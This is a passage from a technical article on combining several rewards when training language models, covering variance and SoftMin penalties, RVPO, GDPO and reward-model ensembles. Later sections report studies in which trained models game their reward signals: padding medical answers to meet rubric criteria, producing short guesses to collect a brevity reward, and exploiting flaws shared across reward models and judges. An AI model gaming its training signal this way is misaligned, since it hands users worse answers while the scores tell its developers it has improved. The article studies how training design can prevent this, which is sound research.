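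(1/m)(1 − α(r_j − mean)/σ).

The slope is negative when r_j is more than 1/α standard deviations above the mean. In a list of m numbers, no entry can be more than √(m − 1) standard deviations above the mean. At α = 0.5, the slope is therefore negative only when an entry is more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is possible with six objectives but not with five. A designer who adds one criterion to a five-part rubric without changing α can create a reward that falls when a response improves.

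On a continuous space of outcomes, a gamble's chance of winning can be arbitrarily small, so no positive coefficient on the standard deviation is small enough to guarantee monotonicity. Suppose a ticket pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the mean minus α standard deviations is negative whenever p is below α²/(1 + α²). At α = 0.25, a free ticket with less than a 1 in 17 chance of winning has a negative score, so it ranks below having no ticket. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, prove that on such spaces a measure built from the mean and a deviation can be monotone only if the deviation never exceeds some fixed multiple of the distance from the mean to the worst outcome. No such multiple exists for the standard deviation, which rules it out. The mean absolute deviation and the semideviations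 remain, as do the other measures in Ogryczak's table whose coefficients do not depend on m.

With a finite list of objectives, the standard deviation is admissible, but its penalty weakens as the list grows. Here is a response that scores 0 on safety and 1 on everything else:

| Number of objectives | 2 | 5 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coefficient for the standard deviation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
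| Plain mean | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Mean minus standard deviation at that coefficient | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Mean minus standard semideviation, coefficient 1 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

With the largest allowed coefficient on the standard deviation, failing one objective lowers the score by 2/m, compared with 1/m under a plain mean. With 17 objectives, an unsafe answer that is otherwise perfect still scores 0.88. The coefficient must be this small to handle responses with one high reward among many low ones, but it also applies to responses with one low reward among many high ones.

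### What the semideviations do differently

Semideviations avoid most of this conflict because they count only shortfalls below the mean. Suppose k of the m rewards are below the mean and the highest reward rises by a small amount ε. The mean rises by ε/m, and so does each of the k shortfalls, so the mean semideviation rises by (k/m)(ε/m). The mean minus the semideviation therefore rises by (ε/m)(1 − k/m), which is positive because the rewards cannot all be below the mean.

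This gain can be very small. For the response (0, 0, 0, 1), a further increase in the fourth reward adds to the score at a rate of 1/16 instead of the usual 1/4, while an increase in any of the others adds at a rate of 5/16. With 17 objectives and one high reward, the rate for that reward is 1/289. Training would push that reward up only weakly, though it would never push it down.

Of the two semideviations that use an average, the standard one penalizes a single deep failure more because it squares the shortfalls before averaging. The lopsided response scores 0.40 with the standard semideviation and 0.55 with the mean semideviation. If its rewards were instead two of 0.9 and two of 0.5, the mean would still be 0.7, but the scores would be 0.56 and 0.60, narrowing the gap from 0.15 to 0.04.

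Han and colleagues also allow the penalty to be a curve instead of a fixed multiple of the deviation. They first scale the deviation so that 1 is its largest safe coefficient. Any increasing function of the scaled deviation that starts at zero then keeps the score monotone, as long as the penalty never grows faster than the scaled deviation. A designer could ignore a mean semideviation of up to 0.1 and subtract only the excess. The lopsided response, with a mean semideviation of 0.15, would then lose 0.05 and score 0.65. A response worth 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 has a mean semideviation of 0.05 and would lose nothing. With this threshold, the score is no longer positively homogeneous, because the 0.1 has to change whenever the units do.

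### Unequal weights

Ogryczak's 2005 report distinguishes two kinds of weight. A distribution weight is the number of clients an entry represents, so an entry with weight 2 is equivalent to two identical clients at one address. A scaling weight multiplies the entry itself, so for objectives it acts like a change of units and can make an even response look uneven. Distribution weights avoid this because they change how much each reward counts in the mean and the dispersion without changing the reward itself.

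With distribution weights that sum to one, the smallest weight w sets the limit for the standard deviation. The worst case is a response that scores 1 only on the objective with that weight, and the calculation for the rare win, with w in place of p, gives

α ≤ √(w/(1 − w)).

With equal weights of 1/m, the limit is again 1/√(m − 1). For four objectives, changing from equal weights to 0.4 on safety and 0.2 on each of the others lowers the limit from 0.577 to 0.5. Adding a formatting criterion with a weight of only 1% lowers it to about 0.1, because the smallest weight limits how strongly the score may penalise unevenness across all the objectives. The same formula applies to the two groups with 90% and 10% of the population, where Williamson and Menon's mean plus standard deviation got worse after the smaller group's loss fell. Any coefficient up to one third avoids that problem.

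The semideviations keep their coefficient of 1 under any distribution weights, because a weighted average of shortfalls cannot exceed the largest one. Subtracting the maximum semideviation from the mean leaves the lowest reward, whether the objective with that reward has a weight of 1% or 40%.

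## RVPO: a variance penalty in language model training

RVPO (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization) applies the variance penalty to language model training. Montero and colleagues at Apple released it in May 2026 and revised their results in October. The name covers two aggregators. The explicit variant is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The other, SoftMin, is the one they recommend and the only one of the two that is monotone.

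### From several rewards to one training signal

RVPO changes one step of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the model, and graders score them. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and compare each total with the rest of the group:

advantage = (the response's total − the group's mean total) / the standard deviation of the group's totals.

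Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

The division discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose one response fails both. If the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in either case, so passing both gives no larger an advantage than passing one.

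GDPO standardises each reward separately and adds afterwards. If R_j is a response's raw score on objective j, its Z-score is

Z_j = (R_j − the group's mean on objective j) / (the group's standard deviation on objective j),

and GDPO uses Z_1 + ... + Z_m. The better response now gets 0.71 for passing one criterion and 1.41 for passing both. A last step centres and rescales these sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that the signal does not grow with the number of objectives.

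Another example from Liu and colleagues doesn't work. Three responses each pass one of two criteria, two passing the first and one passing the second. All totals are 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages, and it does for each reward separately. But the Z-scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on one criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the other, so they cancel in the sum.

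Liu and colleagues found that training with GDPO gave better results than training with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3% higher for one with 4 billion. In the tool-calling runs of *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on held-out tasks with three rewards (0.446 to 0.397), but GRPO matched or slightly exceeded it with four.

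Liu and colleagues also report that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it whatever the weights.

### What RVPO changes

RVPO keeps the Z-scores and replaces their sum with SoftMin:

A = −(1/k) ln of the average of exp(−k Z_j).

The risk coefficient k controls how far the lowest Z-scores dominate. Near k = 0 the formula gives the mean, and the method is GDPO. For very large k it gives the lowest Z-score. In between, SoftMin exceeds the lowest Z-score by at most (ln m)/k, which is 1.42 for 17 objectives and k = 2. Each objective has the weight

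w_j = exp(−k Z_j) / (exp(−k Z_1) + ... + exp(−k Z_m)),

which is the rate at which the score rises when Z_j rises. RVPO then centres and rescales the results over the batch, as GDPO does. Montero and colleagues call this step whitening, but unlike the whitening in GEOMA it leaves the correlations between objectives alone. The change adds less than 1% to the training time.

### The lowest Z-score and the weakest objective

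A Z-score measures a response's standing within its group, so the lowest one need not belong to the objective on which the model is weakest. If a share p of the group passes a criterion, a pass is worth √((1 − p)/p) and a fail −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of 16:

| Responses that pass | Z-score of a pass | Z-score of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 14 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| None or all | 0 | 0 |

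Failing a criterion that nearly every other response passes lowers a response's score far more than failing one that nearly every other response fails. Suppose 2 responses pass a hard criterion and 14 pass an easy one. A response that passes only the hard criterion has Z-scores of 2.65 and −2.65, and one that passes only the easy criterion has −0.38 and 0.38. GDPO scores both at zero. SoftMin at k = 2 scores the first at −2.30 and the second at −0.13, so it strongly favours the response that passed the easy criterion.

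This fits poorly with the purpose of RVPO, which is to stop training from neglecting the "bottleneck" rewards. Measurements by Montero and colleagues are consistent with this. In medical runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, they tracked the rubric position where the model was reliably weakest. On average, SoftMin gave that position 1.009 times an equal share of the weight and the hard minimum gave it 0.922 times, so neither concentrated weight on the weakest criterion.

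The last row of the table is a more basic limit. If all 16 responses violate a safety requirement, each gets a Z-score of zero on it, and training learns nothing from the violation. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, work out how often a group contains both passes and fails. For a model that passes with probability p, the chance is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

where G is the group size. With 16 responses, this is 56% for p = 0.05 and only 15% for p = 0.01. Their own method, DARA, enlarges the signal from rewards that rarely distinguish between responses. It brought the format reward in tool calling to 0.8 within 14 or 15 steps, against 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. But DARA can't create a signal in a group where every response fails.

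### Where the variance comes from

Let μ be the mean of a response's Z-scores, σ² their variance across objectives and δ_j = Z_j − μ the deviation of objective j. Montero and colleagues derive the variance penalty from SoftMin in three steps:

1. Taking the mean out of the exponentials gives A = μ − (1/k) ln of the average of exp(−k δ_j).
2. If k δ_j is small, exp(−k δ_j) is close to 1 − k δ_j + k²δ_j²/2. The deviations average to zero and their squares average to σ², so the average of the exponentials is close to 1 + k²σ²/2.
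3. For small y, ln(1 + y) is close to y. Therefore A ≈ μ − (k/2)σ².

SoftMin thus behaves like a variance penalty with coefficient k/2 when k times each score's deviation from the mean is small. For the scores (0, 0, 0, 0.4) and k = 2, SoftMin gives 0.074 and the approximation gives 0.070. For (0, 0, 0, 4) and the same k, the mean is 1 and the variance is 3, so the approximation gives 1 − 3 = −2, while SoftMin gives 0.14. Both formulas give 0 for (0, 0, 0, 0), so the approximation ranks a response with scores (0, 0, 0, 4) below one that scores 0 on every objective.

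Much of the difference comes from the next term of the expansion, which adds k²/6 times the average of δ_j³. This term is positive when a high outlier causes the spread and negative when a low one does. The scores (4, 4, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) have the same variance, so the variance penalty deducts 3 from the mean of each. SoftMin deducts 2.31 from the first mean and 0.86 from the second.

In the medical runs, k reaches 2, and a Z-score in a group of 16 can be as low as −3.87, so training regularly leaves the range where the two formulas agree.

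### SoftMin and the explicit variant by the axioms

| | SoftMin | Mean minus β times variance |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Yes | No |
| Translation invariant | Yes | Yes |
| Concave | Yes | Yes |
| Positively homogeneous | No | No |
| Symmetric | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Always positive | Can be negative |
| Penalty as the gaps widen | Grows at most in proportion | Grows with the square |

The negative of SoftMin is the entropic risk measure, which is convex but not coherent because it lacks positive homogeneity. This matters little in RVPO, because changing a grader's scale does not change the Z-scores.

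The explicit variant's coefficient β is the λ of the earlier formulas. Montero and colleagues use β = 1 for medicine, so any objective more than 0.5 above the response's mean has a negative weight. They report a spread of about 0.6 across rubric scores under GDPO. If the deviations followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, about a fifth of the weights would be negative. For science they use β = 0.5, which raises the threshold to 1 and, under the same assumption, would make about 5% of the weights negative.

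A rubric with 17 criteria shows what this can do. Suppose half of the group passes each criterion, so that a pass is worth 1 and a fail −1:

| Criteria passed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, as in GDPO | −1 | −0.88 | −0.53 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 1 |
| SoftMin, k = 2 | −1 | −0.97 | −0.87 | −0.69 | −0.63 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Explicit variant, β = 1 | −1 | −1.10 | −1.25 | −1.06 | −0.94 | 0.66 | 1 |

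Under the explicit variant, a response has to pass nine criteria to outscore one that fails them all. SoftMin rises with every pass, but the first pass adds only 0.03 and the last adds 0.71, while the mean rises by 0.12 each time. A weak model's first improvements therefore add little to its reward. Raising k during training reduces this problem because k starts low. The medical schedule starts at k = 0.5, where the first pass adds 0.08.

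### The HealthBench experiments

The main experiments train Qwen2.5 base models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on medical questions. Each question has its own rubric, and another language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. Between 5 and 17 criteria apply to a question, and each counts as one objective. Training lasts 300 steps, with 96 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. Montero and colleagues compare six ways of producing the signal:

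- GRPO with a single score that the judge gives after reading the whole rubric ("implicit")
- GRPO with a weighted sum of the criteria ("explicit")
- GDPO
- the lowest Z-score, or hard minimum
- the explicit variance penalty
- SoftMin, with k rising from 0.5 to 2.0

Montero and colleagues trained with five random seeds at each model size and tested on HealthBench, reporting scores out of 1. At 14 billion parameters, SoftMin averaged 0.254 and GDPO 0.207. SoftMin also scored higher than GDPO at the other two sizes, both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. In the first version of the paper, they had reported 0.261 for SoftMin and 0.215 for GDPO, so the revision lowered both scores and left the gap almost unchanged.

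Comparing methods at the end of training is fairer than comparing their best checkpoints. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest HealthBench score among the six saved during a run, and choosing it by test score inflates the results of any method whose scores fluctuate.

At the end of training, the explicit variant scores far worse than SoftMin at 3 billion parameters, level with it at 7 billion and lower at 14 billion. Negative weights could explain the 3-billion result, since in the 17-criteria example they punish improvement most when a response fails nearly every criterion. For them to explain why the two methods tie at 7 billion and separate again at 14 billion, chance or tuning would also have to play a part.

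No experiment isolates the effect of monotonicity. SoftMin and the explicit variant also differ in how fast the penalty grows with the gaps, and SoftMin's coefficient rises during training while the explicit variant's stays fixed. A cleaner test would compare the variance penalty with Maccheroni and colleagues' repaired version, which caps high scores, at the same β. Monotonicity is not enough to keep training stable, since the hard minimum is also monotone and its final score was 0.000 in a single run at 7 billion parameters.

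These models are all small by late-2026 standards, and Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. A larger model would fail fewer criteria, which would change the Z-scores and the number of groups that carry any signal.

### How much depends on k

Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for k by trying eleven of them on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one training run each. These are some of the results, next to the baselines from the same stage of the work:

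| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, implicit | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| GRPO, explicit | 0.221 | 0.102 |
| GDPO | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| SoftMin, k = 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| SoftMin, k = 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| SoftMin, k = 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| SoftMin, k = 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| SoftMin, k from 0.5 to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| SoftMin, k from 1 to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Hard minimum | 0.191 | 0.000 |

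Raising the starting value of k from 0.5 to 1 changed the final score from the best to the worst. Either the method is extremely sensitive to its schedule or single runs vary a great deal, and one run per setting isn't enough to tell which. The science experiments use the schedule that collapsed here, in which k goes from 1 to 2.

The researchers chose SoftMin's coefficient using HealthBench itself, and plain GDPO has no comparable coefficient to tune, so the comparison at 7 billion parameters somewhat favours SoftMin. This bias affects the results at 3 and 14 billion less, because those runs reused the 7-billion settings unchanged.

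In the first row, a judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one score produced a final result of 0.193, close to SoftMin's 0.204, without a formula for combining objectives.

To choose k in other settings, Montero and colleagues suggest equating the variance penalty (k/2)σ² with the magnitude of the lowest Z-score, averaged over responses. In the rubric runs, this gave a k of about 4.4. The penalty formula is accurate only when k times the deviation is small, and at this k a deviation of 0.6 already gives a product of 2.6. They present the method only as a way to find the right order of magnitude for k.

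### Priorities and unreliable judges

The medical rubrics give essential criteria a weight of 1 and optional criteria a weight of 0.3. RVPO multiplies each raw score by its weight before computing Z-scores, but this has no effect on pass-or-fail criteria because it scales the deviation from the group's mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. Standard RVPO therefore treats essential and optional criteria the same.

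Montero and colleagues also tried multiplying the Z-scores by the weights. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, this raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above standard RVPO's 0.204. When they did the same with SoftMin on the schedule from 0.5 to 2, the final score fell from 0.204 to 0.078. On this evidence, a plain average with sensible weights may work as well as the penalty on unevenness.

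Weights inside SoftMin can be expected to cause trouble for a mathematical reason. They are scaling weights in Ogryczak's sense, which can make an even response look uneven. If a response has Z-scores of 1 on two objectives with weights of 1 and 0.2, SoftMin receives 1 and 0.2. At k = 2 it returns 0.45, as though the response were weak on the less important objective. The score would stay at 1 if the weights were placed in front of the exponentials, where they change only how much each term counts in the average.

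In a further test at 3 billion parameters, with five seeds per condition, they corrupted the judge's verdicts at the rubric position where the model was weakest. The table gives the share of the aggregator's weight that fell on that position, relative to an equal share:

| Condition | SoftMin | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter of the verdicts flipped | 1.12 | 1.70 |
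| Half of the verdicts flipped | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of the passes turned into fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Z-score multiplied by 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

When half of the verdicts are wrong, the criterion carries no information. Both aggregators then give it more weight, because a random score is often low on responses that do well on other criteria. SoftMin increases the weight much less than the hard minimum does. The corruption did no measurable damage, with HealthBench scores between 0.007 lower and 0.008 higher than without it. This is reassuring about random errors in one criterion, but Montero and colleagues did not test a judge with systematic errors, such as passing long answers too readily, which a model can learn to exploit.

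### Science questions and tool calling

The second set of rubric runs used science questions, with a test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. There was one run per method and size. These are the accuracies at the end of training:

| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, implicit | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.359 |
| GRPO, explicit | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.338 |
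| GDPO | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| Hard minimum | 0.283 | 0.308 | 0.293 |
| Explicit variance, β = 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.318 | 0.359 |
| SoftMin, k from 1 to 2 | 0.303 | 0.338 | 0.384 |

With 198 questions, each entry has a statistical error of about 0.03, and SoftMin's lead over GDPO at 14 billion parameters is only two questions. Montero and colleagues treat the comparison as a check that the methods perform comparably. SoftMin does no visible harm here, and neither does the explicit variant, whose lower β produces fewer negative weights.

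The tool-calling experiments used models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trained on two rule-based rewards, one for the format of a response and one for choosing the right function and arguments. Each group had four responses, and k stayed at 1. The paper's abstract and conclusion claim gains over GDPO on HealthBench but not on this task. A penalty on unevenness between rewards has little to correct in much of the task. When Zheng and colleagues tested GRPO, GDPO and three newer methods on the same kind of task, format accuracy was above 99% for all five, except in multi-turn conversations.

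### Whether a higher score means better answers

A HealthBench score counts how many criteria a response meets, and training on rubrics can raise it while making the answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weighted sum of the criteria. The paper then measured coverage, which is the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find.

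| Training signal | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counted only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The model trained on the sum responded to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Two other language models compared answers without a rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs, and the other chose it in 94%.

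These results support the diagnosis behind RVPO, because limiting how far the criteria could compensate for one another recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the criteria themselves. The results also weaken RVPO's main evidence, since a lead of 0.047 in HealthBench score does not establish that the answers improved. Montero and colleagues used different training data and models, and the effect of SoftMin on appropriateness is unknown.

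Length is part of the problem, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found it was not the cause. Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed their appropriateness. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice in a larger medical model. Scoring each criterion separately gave 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, against 50.5 for a single overall score, but the answers grew to about twice the length. The developers chose the overall score despite its lower result.

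### When one reward is easier than the others

A monotone aggregator can still steer training away from the objective that matters most. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified model with two pass-or-fail rewards, one of them easier to earn. Suppose a guess always earns a reward for brevity, while a full attempt at a mathematics problem earns the reward for correctness 60% of the time and is never brief. SoftMin of the raw rewards at k = 2 gives 0.28 for either success alone, so the guess always scores 0.28, the attempt scores 0.17 on average, and training moves toward guessing. The theorem covers every symmetric aggregator that never falls when a reward rises and that gives a positive score for a single success.

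RVPO computes Z-scores first, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The example with the easy and the hard criterion suggests that standardising does not remove the problem, and neither did it help in the experiments by Li and colleagues. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for correctness and for answers under 200 tokens. The first column of results is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts:

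| Training signal | Solved | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Average of the two rewards | 0.220 | 9 |
| Sum of the two Z-scores | 0.217 | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| Brevity counted only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 |

Using the lower of the two rewards gives no credit for brevity alone and falls outside the theorem, but it also fails. A lucky short guess satisfies both rewards, and training apparently produced such guesses before it produced short solutions. The rule in the last row gives 0 to a wrong answer, 0.5 to a correct long one and 1 to a correct short one. It is monotone but deliberately not symmetric. Liu and colleagues had already recommended conditioning an easy reward on a harder one in this way. The rule needs one objective that clearly comes first, but a medical rubric may contain several essential criteria.

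### Rival methods

Other methods from 2026 change the weights on objectives during training instead of penalising unevenness in each response. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a training run with equal fixed weights on accuracy, format and length. Within five steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Their method raises the weight of any reward whose average is low, unstable or no longer improving. On three mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an average accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 37.5% with fixed weights and 55.9% before training. Its format compliance was 70.2%, compared with 94.4% with fixed weights. The method uses the average raw reward across responses, so it can identify an objective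 on which the whole group of responses is weak, which Z-scores conceal.

*DVAO* (2026) also uses variance, but measures it across the responses to a prompt rather than across objectives. It gives more weight to a reward on which the responses differ widely. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) weights each reward by its distance from the maximum. *GD²PO* (2026) drops responses from the update if they are above average on some rewards and below average on others. RVPO keeps these responses and penalizes them, so the model can learn to avoid them.

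RVPO, like a weighted sum, ignores how criteria depend on one another. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. If one criterion makes sense only when another holds, their method reduces the credit for the first whenever the second fails. It improved on a flat sum by up to 15.5% in relative terms across HealthBench and two other benchmarks. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and Rowe (2026) turn some rewards into constraints and find, like Liu and colleagues, that each reward has to be standardised before being combined with the others.

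Zheng and colleagues ran several of these rivals under the same conditions on tool calling. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.5 | 52.6 |
| GDPO | 50.4 | 53.7 |
| DVAO | 48.6 | 54.2 |
| GD²PO | 50.1 | 53.9 |
| DARA | 51.2 | 54.2 |

No method beats GDPO by a full point at either size. Zheng and colleagues describe RVPO as a competing method but did not run it, and no independent replication of its results seems to have appeared.

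## Ensembles of reward models: when disagreement is a sign of error

Before RVPO, researchers had already used a variance penalty in language model training, but they applied it to several scores that all estimated the same thing. A reward model learns from human comparisons of responses to predict which ones people prefer. Training a language model against it for long enough leads to overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses starts to fall. This happens because the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

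Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the worst case (the lowest score) and the variance penalty, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

The mean gives little protection if one model greatly overrates a response. The worst case protects against this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. The variance penalty relies on the models disagreeing about responses that exploit only one of them.

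### The 2023 experiments

To measure overoptimisation, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. They labelled pairs of responses with it and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed.

They optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against these ensembles using best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses, up to 12,500 in this case, and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model itself. With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the reference judge's score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Optimising the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but using the worst case or a variance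 penalty did not.

Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only in combination with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which hurt performance. The table shows how often the final responses beat those obtained with a single reward model, in percent, with noisy labels and λ = 0.5:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
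|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The penalty improves on the mean by 7 or 8 points under PPO but by much less under best-of-n sampling. During PPO training on the mean, the variance between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold, so the language model was moving toward responses they disagreed about. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%, which suggests that the penalty helps by limiting this movement.

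The design favours ensembles in one respect, because random label flips don't push all the reward models in the same wrong direction. Human annotators may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, that could.

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles whose five members came from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. In a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for the other ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. These figures are for the largest reward models, and both ensembles averaged their members' scores.

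The choice of aggregator mattered little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. One alternative was the mean minus the full standard deviation, which gives the standard deviation a coefficient of 1. Ogryczak's limit on that coefficient is 0.5 for an ensemble of five, so this rule can lower a response's score even when one member rates it higher and none rates it lower.

Even the separately pretrained ensembles shared errors. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the models in the ensemble favoured these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves responses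 far from the data the reward models learned from, and that the models all extrapolate to these responses in the same wrong way.

More recent work finds the same problem in language models that act as judges. If m judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges were worth 2.2. At that level of correlation, no number of further judges would bring the total above 2.6.

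Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this does to a variance penalty. In a simple version of their model, judge j's error on a response is c + u_j, where c is common to all the judges and u_j is judge j's own. With m judges, the average score has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/m. The expected variance between the judges is ((m − 1)/m) Var(u), which does not contain c at all. Here are two panels of four judges:

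| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Variance between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with shared errors | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0425 | 0.0075 |
| Panel with separate errors | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The penalty is four times as large for the second panel, although its average is about four times as accurate. Scores alone can't show how much error the judges share. If all four judges give 0.8, the quality may be 0.8, or it may be 0.5 with a shared error of 0.3.

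### When one model's score jumps

Suppose four reward models each score a response at 0.5, and after a change to the response the fourth gives it 0.9. These are the results under several rules:

| Rule | Scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SoftMin, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0.574 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.5 | 0.585 |
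| Mean minus 4 × variance | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.427 |

If the four scores measure separate objectives, such as accuracy, format, safety and helpfulness, the response has become more helpful without getting worse on the others, so the last two rules are wrong.

If all four models estimate the same quality, the jump is evidence about both the response and the models. Suppose one response in ten exploits a flaw the models share, so they score it 0.5 or more when its true quality is 0.2. Suppose one model jumps well above the others on half of these exploits but on only 2% of honest responses. When all four scores are 0.5, the probability of an exploit is about 5%, and the expected quality is 0.48. After the jump, the probability rises to 74% and the expected quality falls to 0.31, even if an honest response with these scores is worth the full average of 0.6.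 A lower score is therefore the right estimate even without any aversion to risk.

This depends on the jump casting doubt on the other three scores. If the exploit fools only the fourth model and the true quality is 0.5, as the other three models score it, the expected quality after the jump is 0.53. Ignoring such an outlier is sensible and leaves the score near 0.5. Violating monotonicity therefore makes sense for an ensemble only when disagreement is a sign that the agreeing models are also wrong.

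In a standard case, a cautious estimate should not fall when a piece of evidence improves. Suppose the models' errors are independent and normal with a known standard deviation of 0.2, and nothing else is known about the quality. A Bayesian estimate then rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Its standard deviation is 0.2/√4 = 0.1 both before and after the jump, because the noise level is already known and does not have to be inferred from the spread of the four scores. A lower confidence bound one standard deviation below the estimate therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

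The bound can fall if the noise level has to be estimated from the same four scores. The usual 95% lower bound is then 0.6 − 2.35 × 0.1, or about 0.37, down from 0.5 before the jump. But the 0.5 is the suspicious figure, since it is correct only if four identical scores prove there is no error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%. A designer can avoid most of this problem by estimating the noise level from many responses and keeping it fixed, so that raising a score can no longer lower the bound.

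Hahami and colleagues also show that Bayesian reasoning alone does not produce a penalty. In one common formulation of training, averaging over uncertainty about the reward gives a bonus for variance. For the scores after the jump, with the counterpart of k = 2, the effective reward is 0.634, above the mean. The penalty appears if we instead assume an adversary who can shift probability toward the low scores but is penalized for doing so. The result is SoftMin, which equals the variance penalty if the uncertainty is normal, as with exponential utility and normal returns.

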